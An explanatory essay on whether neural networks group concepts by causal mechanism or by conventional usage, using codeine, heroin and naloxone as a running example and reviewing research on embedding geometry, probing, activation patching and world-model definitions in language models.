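# Whether neural networks organize concepts by causal mechanism or by conventional usage

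## What it means to organize a concept by mechanism or by usage

A neural network trained on text stores each concept as a pattern of numbers, and some of these patterns are closer together than others. Two concepts can be close because the same process produces their effects. They can also be close because people mention them in the same settings, or because a law or a profession classifies them together. Often both kinds of closeness are present, so it hardly matters which one a network has learned. It matters for codeine and heroin, which act on the body in similar ways but are mentioned in different settings and treated differently by the law.

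Codeine binds only weakly to the μ-opioid receptor, the protein on nerve cells through which opioids relieve pain and slow breathing. *Domestic Abuse of Codeine* attributes codeine's effects largely to the morphine that the body makes from it. The body also turns heroin into 6-acetylmorphine and morphine, as *Molecular Docking and Dynamic Simulation Revealed the Potential Inhibitory Activity* explains. Both drugs can therefore kill by slowing breathing, which is the main cause of death in opioid overdose according to *Slow dissociation kinetics of fentanyls and nitazenes correlates with reduced sensitivity*. The antidote, naloxone, works by occupying the receptor so that the opioid cannot. CDC's *5 Things to Know About Naloxone* lists heroin and codeine together among the drugs whose overdoses naloxone can reverse.

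People usually write about codeine and heroin in different contexts. Manufacturers often combine codeine with paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States), and patients generally do not think it harmful, as *Pharmacological Aspects of Over-the-Counter Opioid Drugs Misuse* notes, so the word appears in advice about aches and coughs. The word "heroin" appears in writing about crime and addiction. *A linguistic analysis of dehumanization toward substance use across three decades* computed word vectors (one list of numbers per word, learned from the words that appear near it) from news articles of 1986, 2000, 2010 and 2020, and "heroin" was close to "addict" in all four years. *Detecting Novel and Emerging Drug Terms Using Natural Language Processing* (Simpson, Adams and colleagues, 2018) used a similar method on American tweets from July 2016 and found the 200 terms closest to "ganja". Fifty-seven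 of them concerned drugs other than cannabis, including opium, magic mushrooms and MDMA, which act on the brain quite differently. Neither study measured the distance between codeine and paracetamol, so the expectation that they would be close rests on how people sell and discuss codeine. British law also separates codeine from heroin. The government's guide, *Drugs penalties*, puts heroin and cocaine in Class A and codeine in the lower Class B.

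Few writers have discussed whether naloxone would help someone who has drunk a bottle of codeine cough syrup and is barely breathing. Anyone who groups codeine with heroin will correctly answer yes, but anyone who groups it with paracetamol has no reason to think so. Grouping heroin with cocaine leads people to expect naloxone to work on a cocaine overdose too, but it does nothing for one, as the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Does naloxone reverse any overdose?* explains.

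For predicting prison sentences, however, cocaine is a better analogy for heroin than codeine is. The maximum sentence in Britain for possessing heroin or cocaine is seven years, compared with five for codeine. But the legal grouping differs between Britain and the United States, whereas the receptor works the same way in both. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's *Drug Scheduling* puts heroin in Schedule I, cocaine in Schedule II, and codeine tablets and codeine cough syrup in two further schedules.

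A neural network represents an input or a concept as a pattern of activations, the numbers that its units produce as they process an input. If the representation of codeine lies near that of heroin, much of what the network has learned about heroin will tend to carry over to codeine, whereas if it lies near that of paracetamol, what the network has learned about paracetamol will tend to carry over instead.

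### A causal mechanism in two variables

It helps to write a mechanism down. Let R be the share of a person's μ-opioid receptors that a drug has activated, from 0 to 1, and let B be breaths per minute. With numbers chosen for illustration:

R := u

B := 14 − 12R + v

The sign := means "is set by", so each line describes a process and has a direction. The term u stands for whatever determines receptor activation, mainly the drug and the dose, and v for everything else that affects breathing. A person with R = 0.9 and v = 0 takes 3.2 breaths a minute.

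An intervention replaces one line and leaves the other unchanged. If naloxone replaces the first line with R := 0.1, breathing rises to 12.8. The second line is the causal mechanism, the process that produces the outcome, and it determines what breathing would be at values of R that nobody has observed.

In records of past overdoses, R and B would move together, so a statistician could predict either from the other without learning which one to change. A ventilator changes B but not the receptors. Codeine and heroin share the second line but differ in u. If Parliament moved codeine to Class A, neither line would change.

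R is also a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that affects the observed data. Hardly any document reports the share of activated receptors, but that share influences what paramedics, coroners and patients write.

### Why the two overlap

That influence blurs the contrast between mechanism and usage. People write in response to the world, so their habits of writing carry traces of how the world works. For example, the naloxone page quoted above lists heroin and codeine together, so training on that page exposes a network to the grouping. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) develops this idea into a theory in which each sentence in a corpus is a sample that depends on the pooled bodily experience of the society that produced it. The theory is a framing and does not establish how much information about mechanism reaches the text. Some does, since *Symmetry in language statistics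 shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces latent variables such as season and geography in word statistics.

Researchers have long disagreed about how much meaning a learner could extract from text alone. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Piantadosi and Hill locate meaning in the relations among a system's internal states, which would allow a model to learn significant aspects of meaning from text. Søgaard goes further and argues that even reference, the link between a word and the thing it names, is probably learnable from raw text. Lake and Murphy object that models built on word distributions approximate people's judgments of similarity but miss the perceptual content, goals and beliefs that words carry. How much a model could learn about codeine from text probably depends on who wrote the text, because toxicologists often mention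 the receptor the drug acts on and headache sufferers rarely do.

Conventional classifications can also reflect causal mechanisms. The DEA schedules drugs by their accepted medical use and their potential for abuse and dependence, which depends partly on pharmacology. US law also covers unscheduled substances intended for human consumption if their structure or pharmacology is substantially similar to that of a Schedule I or II drug. A network that learned only the US schedules would therefore learn some pharmacology too.

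For some concepts, an institution is part of the mechanism. Philosophers distinguish natural kinds, whose members resemble one another whatever anyone calls them, from social kinds, which depend on people's attitudes and practices. Morphine is a natural kind, and money is the usual example of a social kind. On John Searle's account, which the philosopher Larue summarizes, a piece of paper is money because people collectively recognize it as money. Similarly, a felony exists only where a legal system has created the category. Predicting what would happen if a legislature reclassified an offence requires knowledge of statutes, courts and sentences, so a network that grouped "felony" with them would correctly reflect its causes.

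Many categories combine mechanism and usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) distinguishes what sets a category up from what a thing must be like to belong to it. For example, lawmakers and officials set up Schedule II, but a powder belongs to it because of its chemistry. What "organized by mechanism" means therefore depends on the question someone is asking, and isn't simply how a chemist would organize things. Codeine's chemistry determines whether naloxone works, while the statute determines the criminal sentence. A useful experiment needs cases in which the mechanism and the usage context point to different answers.

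### Four tests

Engineers tend to call any internal pattern a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a stricter definition. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behavior. Information here means mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the amount by which knowing Y reduces the average surprise, H, of X. Something can carry information about a feature without representing it. A street map, for example, carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent them, because nobody finding their way with it does anything that depends on ink. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent the world or merely features of text, so even a state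 that meets all four conditions might encode only usage.

Researchers can use four tests, each more demanding than the last. The weakest is decoding, in which researchers train a probe, a simple and usually linear model, to read a property from a network's activations. If the probe can identify opioids among drugs it was not trained on, the activations contain information that distinguishes opioids from other drugs, but the network may not use it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as giving an upper bound on the relevant information that a model could use.

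Even a perfect probe score can be weak evidence of how a network organizes concepts. In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) probed two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the biomedical OpenBioLLM-8B. The probes had to separate the names of opposed drug classes, such as adrenergic alpha-agonists (which stimulate a receptor) and alpha-antagonists (which block it). Probes using activations summed over the whole class name separated them almost perfectly, and did just as well on the vectors that enter the first layer, before the network has computed anything. Because the two names consist of different word pieces, a probe could score as well just by detecting which pieces were present.

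A stricter test is whether a probe can read the property better from the network than from word associations alone. The usual baseline is the static word embedding, which gives each word one fixed vector, learned from counts of how often words appear near each other, without processing the sentence. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) found that these vectors support much of the decoding that researchers have taken as evidence of world models. Barenholtz recommends reporting how large a network's advantage over them is, and whether the network makes finer distinctions along the same lines or has a different type of structure. A network that passes this test contains information that the fixed vectors lack. That information could still be a richer set of associations, which separates codeine in a cough remedy from codeine in a coroner's report, and the network might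 not use it.

To find out what a network uses, researchers change some of its activations, hold the rest of the input and the network fixed, and see what happens to the output. In steering, they add a vector to the activations. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. Khwaja and colleagues used patching. They asked their models which of two compounds, ergotamine or araldite, belongs to the vasoconstrictor agents (the right answer is ergotamine), then asked the same about bronchoconstrictor agents, which reverses the answer. Copying activations for the class name from the first run into the second pushed the answer back towards ergotamine. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full restoration), the effect of patching the feed-forward layers in blocks of up to ten peaked at an average of 0.76 for the tokens of the class name.

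The answers of these two models therefore depend on those activations. It remains uncertain what the activations encode, because the experiment would give the same result whether they represented the label "vasoconstrictor" or the narrowing of blood vessels. The experiment also covered only the names of drug classes, not individual drugs. The test is sharper if the experimenter specifies in advance which answers should change and which should not. For example, an edit that removed codeine's opioid action from the network should change its answer about naloxone but not its answer about Class B. An edit that disturbed both answers equally would be poor evidence that the network represents the mechanism separately.

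The most demanding test uses a new task or a distribution shift, in which the conditions of use differ from those of training. For example, if a network's training text never mentioned nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids, and it was then told that they activate the μ-opioid receptor, it ought to infer that naloxone would help. But it could choose the right antidote and still get the dose wrong. On the simple account of how naloxone competes for the receptor, it should reverse all opioids equally well, yet *Slow dissociation kinetics of fentanyls and nitazenes correlates with reduced sensitivity* cites numerous reports of nitazene and fentanyl overdoses that needed more naloxone than heroin overdoses do.

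A network that succeeds on one shift may therefore fail on the next. A correct answer can also come from a chance resemblance between the task and the training text, so the strongest evidence combines a new task with an intervention. The network should answer correctly in the new setting, then stop doing so when researchers disrupt the representation thought to produce its answers.

### A definition of "having a world model"

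Much of the argument over these tests is about whether a network has a "world model", a phrase people use in incompatible ways. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) proposed a definition that experimenters could test networks against. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world W is a real living room. A camera, represented by the function α, turns the room into images, and the first part of the network, f₁, turns the images into activations Z. The rest of the network uses Z to compute motor commands. The candidate world model M is a floor plan marked with the robot's position.

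The network contains this world model if a simple function g, such as a linear probe, recovers from the activations the same floor plan that a simple description φ gives of the room. That is, φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) to a good approximation for every state w of the room. Both g and φ have to be simple, because a sufficiently complicated g could construct the floor plan itself, and almost any network would then qualify.

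Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. This condition formalizes the comparison with word associations, and they point out that co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear model of geography and social structure. They call a world model "emergent" only if no simple function could read it from the output either, since a network trained to report sentiment will obviously encode sentiment.

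A world model is "causal" if its state predicts some aspect of what the network produces. Li and colleagues give the example of a 2017 network that Radford and colleagues had trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed that unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. Finally, a world model may be "local", meaning valid for only some inputs, and Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the best that general-purpose systems will offer.

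The definition depends on what happens inside the network, so even a lookup table that predicted every tic-tac-toe position perfectly would not count as having a model of the game. More important for the question of mechanism, Li and colleagues require only that the network represent the current state of the world, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. In the overdose example, a network could meet all their conditions for R and B, the state of the patient, without representing what naloxone would do.

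## How word co-occurrence gives representations their shape

In a static word embedding, the vectors for the month names form a circle in calendar order, and those for the names of American states form an arrangement that resembles the country. Training produces these vectors from word co-occurrence counts, which contain no calendar or map. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, by Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, derives these shapes from the counts. It compares the results with embeddings trained on English Wikipedia, Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B, and Google's EmbeddingGemma, a 308-million-parameter network that turns a passage of text into a single vector.

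### From counts to vectors

Let P_ij be the proportion of all co-occurrences in a text that involve words i and j. Karkada and colleagues counted words up to 16 places apart and gave closer pairs more weight. Let P_i be the overall frequency of word i. If two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would be about P_i × P_j. The normalized co-occurrence matrix, M*, records how far each pair departs from that:

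M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)] ≈ log [P_ij / (P_i P_j)]

An entry is zero if two words co-occur as often as expected by chance, positive if they co-occur more often, and negative if they co-occur less often. The expression on the right is pointwise mutual information, an older measure of how strongly two words are associated. For words that appear together twice as often as expected by chance, M* is 0.67 and pointwise mutual information is 0.69. The two measures differ most for words that never appear together, where pointwise mutual information goes to minus infinity and M* is −2. M* is easier to fit because it stays finite.

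Word2vec, a widely used method for learning word embeddings, goes through a text pulling together the vectors of words that appear near each other and pushing others apart. Levy and Goldberg connected this procedure to the matrix of pointwise mutual information in 2014, as *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) recounts. Karkada and others later showed that word2vec comes close to solving a simpler problem, which is to find vectors whose dot products match the entries of M*. (The dot product of two vectors is large when they are long and point the same way.)

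The solution uses the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a list of values, one per word, that multiplication by the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The embedding is then

W_iμ = Φ_iμ √|Λ_μμ|

where W_iμ is coordinate number μ of word i, Φ_iμ is that word's value in eigenvector number μ, and Λ_μμ is the matching eigenvalue. An eigenvector and its eigenvalue together make up an eigenmode. A vocabulary of 25,000 words has 25,000 eigenmodes, and an embedding with 1,000 dimensions keeps the 1,000 strongest.

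### Four seasons on a circle

Suppose a text gave these entries of M* for the four seasons:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Spring | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Summer | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

In this text, neighbouring seasons appear together about 1.2 times as often as chance, and opposite seasons about half as often.

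Multiplying the matrix by the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 for every season, so this pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. It has the same value for every season, so it does not distinguish them. Researchers remove it by centring, which means subtracting the group's average vector from each member's vector.

The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) contrasts winter with summer. The winter row gives 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6, the summer row gives −1.6, and the other two rows give 0, so the eigenvalue is 1.6. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1), which contrasts spring with autumn, has the same eigenvalue. The remaining pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), has eigenvalue 0, so it contributes nothing.

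Eigenvectors have length 1 by convention, so each 1 in the two surviving patterns becomes 1/√2, and multiplying by √1.6 gives 0.89. This puts winter at (0.89, 0), spring at (0, 0.89), summer at (−0.89, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.89). The four points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius about 0.89.

The circle is round because the two contrasts have equal eigenvalues, and that equality depends on what people write. If writers began to compare spring with autumn, raising the entry for that pair from −0.6 to 0.2, the eigenvalue for the spring-autumn contrast would fall to 0.8. Those two seasons would then move in to 0.63 from the centre on the same two axes, even though the weather had not changed.

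### Months, years and places

The seasons matrix has what physicists call translation symmetry: each entry depends only on how far apart the two seasons are, and not on which seasons they are. Karkada and colleagues state the condition as

P_ij = P_i P_j C(dist(x_i, x_j))

where x_i is the position of word i on some continuum, such as the calendar, and C is a function of distance alone. They proved that if the words are evenly spaced on a continuum that wraps around, and the embedding has enough dimensions, then the coordinates of each word are waves:

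w_i = √(2/N) × [√λ₁ cos(k₁x_i), √λ₁ sin(k₁x_i), √λ₂ cos(k₂x_i), √λ₂ sin(k₂x_i), …]

N is the number of words in the group, k₁ and k₂ are the frequencies of the waves, and λ₁ and λ₂ are their eigenvalues, which depend on how co-occurrence changes with distance. For the seasons, N is 4 and λ₁ is 1.6, so the radius is again 0.89.

In representations of the months of the year, the first pair of coordinates completes one cycle a year and traces a circle. The second pair completes two cycles a year and bends the circle into a saddle in a three-dimensional plot. On Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of two months falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them. This makes the coordinates with the fewest cycles per year the strongest, so the circle is the most prominent shape.

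Historical years do not wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve with smaller ripples from the faster waves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains similar ripples in a language model's representation of character counts as a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping different counts distinguishable. Both explanations could be right. For places, which vary in two dimensions, the strongest patterns should change slowly across the map. The states are unevenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues had to compute these patterns numerically.

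The waves also explain why a linear probe can read a date or a position from word vectors. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and adding faster waves improves the approximation. According to the theory, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of components the probe uses. Karkada and colleagues confirmed the timeline rate with the Wikipedia vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. The same argument might explain some of the coordinates and dates that researchers have decoded from Llama-2.

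The predictions fit well, although much of the evidence in the original paper is side-by-side plots. The theory correctly predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute sizes, because its simplest version assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, while the real matrix has about as many negative as positive ones. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured the fit for months on a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The interval between two months accounted for 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence. Predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels.

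When the fit fails, it is often because of how people use the words. In the Wikipedia vectors, "May" lies off the circle because it is also a verb. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which are the subject of a great many Wikipedia articles. Gemma 2 2B processes numbers one digit at a time, and it gives similar representations to 1735, 1835 and 1935. Its strongest pattern for the states separated those with two-part names, such as West Virginia, from the rest. Karkada and colleagues left that pattern out of their comparison. Gemma can correct for some of these effects. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the distortion in the word's representation fades through the layers.

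### The circle without the month pairs

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes from phrases such as "between March and April" by removing the co-occurrence of months with one another. Their abstract gives the example of removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but in the experiment they left the text alone and set P_ij equal to P_i P_j for every pair of months, which made the corresponding entry of M* zero. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months (leaving out May) still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors closely matched the original values of the erased entries.

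An embedding with as many dimensions as words can store the zeros, but one with 1,000 dimensions keeps only the strongest patterns in the whole vocabulary. The seasonal pattern is among them because so many words follow it. For example, "ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" appear more with "August".

Karkada and colleagues model this with a latent variable t, the time of year. Each word i has a favourite time t_i, and its probability at time t is

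P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − t_i)]

where g is a function that peaks when t equals t_i and averages zero over the year. Suppose that, once the time of year is fixed, the appearance of one word has no effect on the chance of another. Averaging over the year then gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

where K(Δ) is the average over the year of g(u) × g(u + Δ). This is translation symmetry again, but now it follows from the existence of a season and does not have to be assumed. For example, let g be a cosine wave of height 0.8, so that a word is 1.8 times as common as usual at its peak and 0.2 times as common six months later. Two words with the same peak then co-occur 1.32 times as often as chance, and two words with opposite peaks 0.68 times as often. Nobody has to mention both words in a sentence about the calendar.

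The model also explains why erasing the month pairs has so little effect. The eigenvalues of the seasonal pattern, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The erased block always has 12 × 12 = 144 entries, so with enough seasonal words, erasing it is too small a change to disturb the leading eigenvectors.

If this explanation is right, a few seasonal words should be enough to restore the circle, and words with no season should not. With the month pairs still at zero, a matrix containing only the months and ten strongly seasonal words did put the months in a circle. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not put them in order. Adding more helper words made the reconstruction more accurate, and seasonal words helped more than randomly chosen ones. The researchers had identified the seasonal words by how closely their vectors matched those of the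 months, so the test shows that such words can carry seasonal information, but not how many words in ordinary text do.

Deeper networks can also relate items that never appear together. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to memorize the links of an artificial graph. The resulting vectors reflected how many steps separated two points, even when no training example contained both. The researchers found this hard to explain, since a lookup table would have fitted the data just as well.

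A network can also adopt the shape of the co-occurrence counts because it has too few dimensions to give every feature its own. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders, which compress and then reconstruct their input, on records of which words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. The months formed a circle in both the raw data and the compressed vectors. A circle is useful under compression because "December" can help to reconstruct "Christmas". In a toy version with twelve artificial features correlated like months, the circle disappeared once the network had twelve dimensions, one for each feature. Noroozizadeh and colleagues got their geometry without a shortage of dimensions, so compression can't be the only cause.

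### Analogies and hierarchies

Some latent variables are discrete. Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe each word by a list of binary attributes, such as royal or not and female or male. They assume that each attribute affects the surrounding words independently of the others. The probabilities then multiply, so their logarithms add, and the pointwise mutual information becomes a sum with one term per attribute. In the resulting embedding, changing one attribute always moves a word by the same amount in the same direction. The step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so king − man + woman gives queen.

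As with the months, the pattern remains without the co-occurrences that seem to produce it. Korchinski and colleagues removed the co-occurrences of the word pairs in each family of analogies from a Wikipedia matrix, and accuracy fell very little, because every other word associated with royalty, or with women, still carries the attribute.

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) extended the theory to "is a" relations (an owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal). They took these relations from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of concepts, and found that words separated by fewer steps on its tree co-occur more often. The theory then predicts that the strongest components should make the broadest distinctions. For a small tree of organisms, one component separated plants from animals, and the next two separated birds from fish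 and flowers from trees. The same pattern appeared in word2vec vectors and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B. Nava and Wyart conclude that this geometry does not require a special mechanism for hierarchies.

### How much carries over to language models

The proofs apply to static word embeddings. A language model changes its representations at every layer according to the surrounding text, and co-occurrence counts alone describe that process less well. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) averaged attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information from one word to another, over a large body of text. They used each model's averages to predict how the mean representation of each word changes from layer to layer. This worked for models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, and predictions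 based on co-occurrence counts were worse. But the averages correlate strongly with the counts, which Adler and colleagues think is why the counts seem to matter so much in real models. In three Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, replacing all attention with its average did not affect how well the models predicted text early in training, but it did later. This suggests that models learn word statistics first and then build context-specific computation on them.

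A model may also represent concepts in a circle without using that circle to calculate. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle, so it could work out "six months after August" by moving halfway around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the model instead adds 6 and 8 with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for other sums, gets 14, and converts that to February.

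Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined the ring of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. If the ring represented continuous time, the stretch between Monday and Tuesday should represent Monday evening. In Llama, clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering along the ring hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but an equally large push off the ring changed it by one to two hours. The ring therefore behaves more like seven separate points than a continuous representation of time. Other curves seem to be continuous. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, steered along the curves for colour and temperature, and the output changed smoothly.

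### Similar shapes, different causes

The mathematics does not depend on what produces the co-occurrence counts. Storan and colleagues applied an extended version to the chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The 24 major and minor chords formed the circle of fifths, the standard arrangement of keys in Western music, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the prediction. The regularity in how these chords occur together comes largely from a tradition of composing.

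In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) decoded a map of the night sky from most of the open models of about 100 billion parameters that they tested, with a median error as low as 12 to 21 degrees. Storan and colleagues looked for the source of such a map in text. In their 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of star and constellation names had almost nothing to do with their positions, mainly because the names have other uses. In four astronomy books totalling 131,000 words, names co-occurred more when the objects were close together in the sky, and embeddings made from those books contained a rough sphere. Storan and colleagues had picked these four out of 24 because their co-occurrence counts matched positions in the sky, so the result shows only that suitable text can supply the map. Here the map came from observing guides,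 which describe the sky region by region.

Representations learned from word co-occurrence place words close together when they are used in similar contexts, even if the things they name don't affect each other. A star map has a similar limit. It records the directions of stars as seen from Earth, so two stars can be neighbours on the map and hundreds of light years apart. The map is useful for pointing a telescope, but not for working out which stars affect each other.

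The circle of months mixes causal mechanism with convention. Prieto and colleagues found that "summer" and "Christmas" both lined up with the months in which people mention them. Summer comes when it does because of the tilt of the Earth's axis, but Christmas falls in December because churches and governments set the date. In New Zealand, people ski in July and celebrate Christmas in December. Two networks with exactly the same circle of months could date a New Zealand ski trip differently. One that had learned what causes the seasons would put the trip in July and keep Christmas in December, whereas one that had learned only how northern writers use the words would put the trip in December.

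## Which groupings appear when concepts, places and dates are read out of a model

Co-occurrence brings both "wolf" and "leash" closer to "dog", but for different reasons. Dogs and wolves are taxonomically related because they belong to the same category and share many features. A dog and a leash have little in common, but they are thematically related because they play complementary roles in the same scene. *Semantic Relatedness and Taxonomic Word Embeddings* (Kacmajor, Klubička and colleagues, 2020) gives river and brook as a taxonomic pair, and doctor and nurse as a thematic one. The definitions in *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) suggest swapping the words as a rough test. "Brook" can replace "river" in many sentences, but "mug" can't replace "coffee".

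Static word embeddings trained on running text capture thematic relations better than taxonomic ones. Kacmajor and colleagues summarize experiments in which distances between word vectors matched people's relatedness judgments poorly on taxonomic datasets, while distances in WordNet and similar hand-built resources matched them poorly on thematic datasets. The training text seems to matter more than the learning method, since the same word2vec algorithm produces taxonomic vectors when trained on word sequences generated by random walks through WordNet.

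A relation can have little effect on the distances between vectors and still be easy to decode. In *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, Klubička and Kelleher (2023) trained a probe to pick the broader term in pairs such as "north" and "direction". They measured its performance by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Word2vec vectors learned from news text scored 0.92, almost as high as vectors learned from walks through WordNet (0.93). With GloVe, another embedding method, vectors learned from ordinary text scored 0.93 and the WordNet vectors scored 0.88. Words like "direction" may have raised the scores somewhat, because they are the broader term in almost any pair.

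The distinction between taxonomic and thematic relations does not reliably match the one between mechanism and usage. Dogs resemble wolves because of common ancestry, so that taxonomic relation does reflect mechanism. But "prescription drugs" is a taxonomic category that legislators created, and naloxone and heroin are thematically related because they act on the same receptor. A model that sorts concepts perfectly into categories may therefore have learned the categories from biology or from the law.

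### Agreement with Wikidata and with people

Wikidata is a public database in which volunteers record facts as links between entries, for example that Hefei is the capital of Anhui. In *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023) compared it with about twenty language models from the GPT, OPT, Pythia and BERT families. For each of 20,000 common English words, they took one vector from a language model and another from a system trained on Wikidata's links. They used 16,000 of the words to find the rotation and rescaling that best lined up the two sets of vectors, then applied it to the other 4,000 and checked whether each word's vector landed near its counterpart.

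Rotating and rescaling a set of points leaves the relative distances between them unchanged, so it can align a model's words with Wikidata's only if the two arrange words in similar ways. For the best model, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the right word was among the 50 nearest more than 60% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. Within each family, larger models usually matched Wikidata better. Words with a single dictionary meaning matched better than words with four or more.

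Christiansen and colleagues describe Wikidata's contents as "collective, institutional knowledge". The Wikidata vectors place entries close together when a link joins them, whether the link records a biological fact or an administrative one. A model could match these vectors by learning how animals are related, which city governs which province, or both. The result therefore supports a narrower conclusion than their claim that it settles the debate over whether language models understand language.

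Comparisons with people have a similar limitation, though they show that models have improved. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) asked four models whether a shovel is more like an alligator or a spanner. FLAN-T5-XXL and FLAN-UL2 chose the alligator, while two of OpenAI's davinci models chose the spanner. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024) assigned each of 1,112 object concepts to the category whose average representation was nearest. Language models got about 90% right, more than the static embedding fastText.

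The largest comparison used odd-one-out questions, in which a person or model sees three objects and picks the one that doesn't belong. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Du and colleagues analyzed 4.7 million such judgments about 1,854 objects, from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. They reduced each set of judgments to 66 dimensions. The models' dimensions were easy to interpret (one was "animal-related") and aligned strongly with people's. But people group things partly by convention, so this agreement is weak evidence about whether the models group concepts by causal mechanism.

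Agreement is weaker when models come up with examples themselves. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) asked Italian speakers and language models to name members of everyday categories, and found no significant overlap between the two sets of answers. Models did better with categories that people learn from books, such as mammals, than with those that rest on common sense. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) found a textbook category of this kind inside Gemma 2 2B. It compared the internal features that mattered for each of 26 animals and clustered the animals by how much these features overlapped. The resulting tree separated the broad classes very accurately, with some notable mistakes at the levels of order and family. Biological classification follows common descent, so the tree reflects a real process, but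 the model could have learned the classification from the many texts that state it outright.

### A map of the world in Llama-2

Places allow a sharper test, because a place's location doesn't depend on what anyone writes about it. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Meta's Llama-2 models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes on these activations to predict latitude and longitude. They used the same method to predict the death years of 37,539 historical figures, and repeated it for smaller regions and other kinds of dates.

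Gurnee and Tegmark measured success with R², which compares a probe's squared errors with the squared errors from always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0. On places it had not seen in training, the probe scored 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 for the largest. The scores for year of death were 0.79 and 0.84. When plotted, the predicted locations look like a blurred world map. They concluded that the models have the "basic ingredients of a world model", though not a causal one.

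They also raised the most important objection themselves, which is that the map might be in the probe rather than the network. Suppose a network has a separate feature for each country and no other information about location. A probe could learn from its training examples that the "Peru" feature means 9 degrees south and 75 degrees west, and place every Peruvian town at that point.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then used them to locate places in that country. They scored each place by the fraction of other places that the probe put closer to its true location, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. For the largest model, the score worsened from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real map, since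 the model might have features for groups larger than countries.

Some evidence suggests that Llama-2 uses such information, at least for dates. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model whose activity followed the release dates of songs, films and books. Setting this activity to different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

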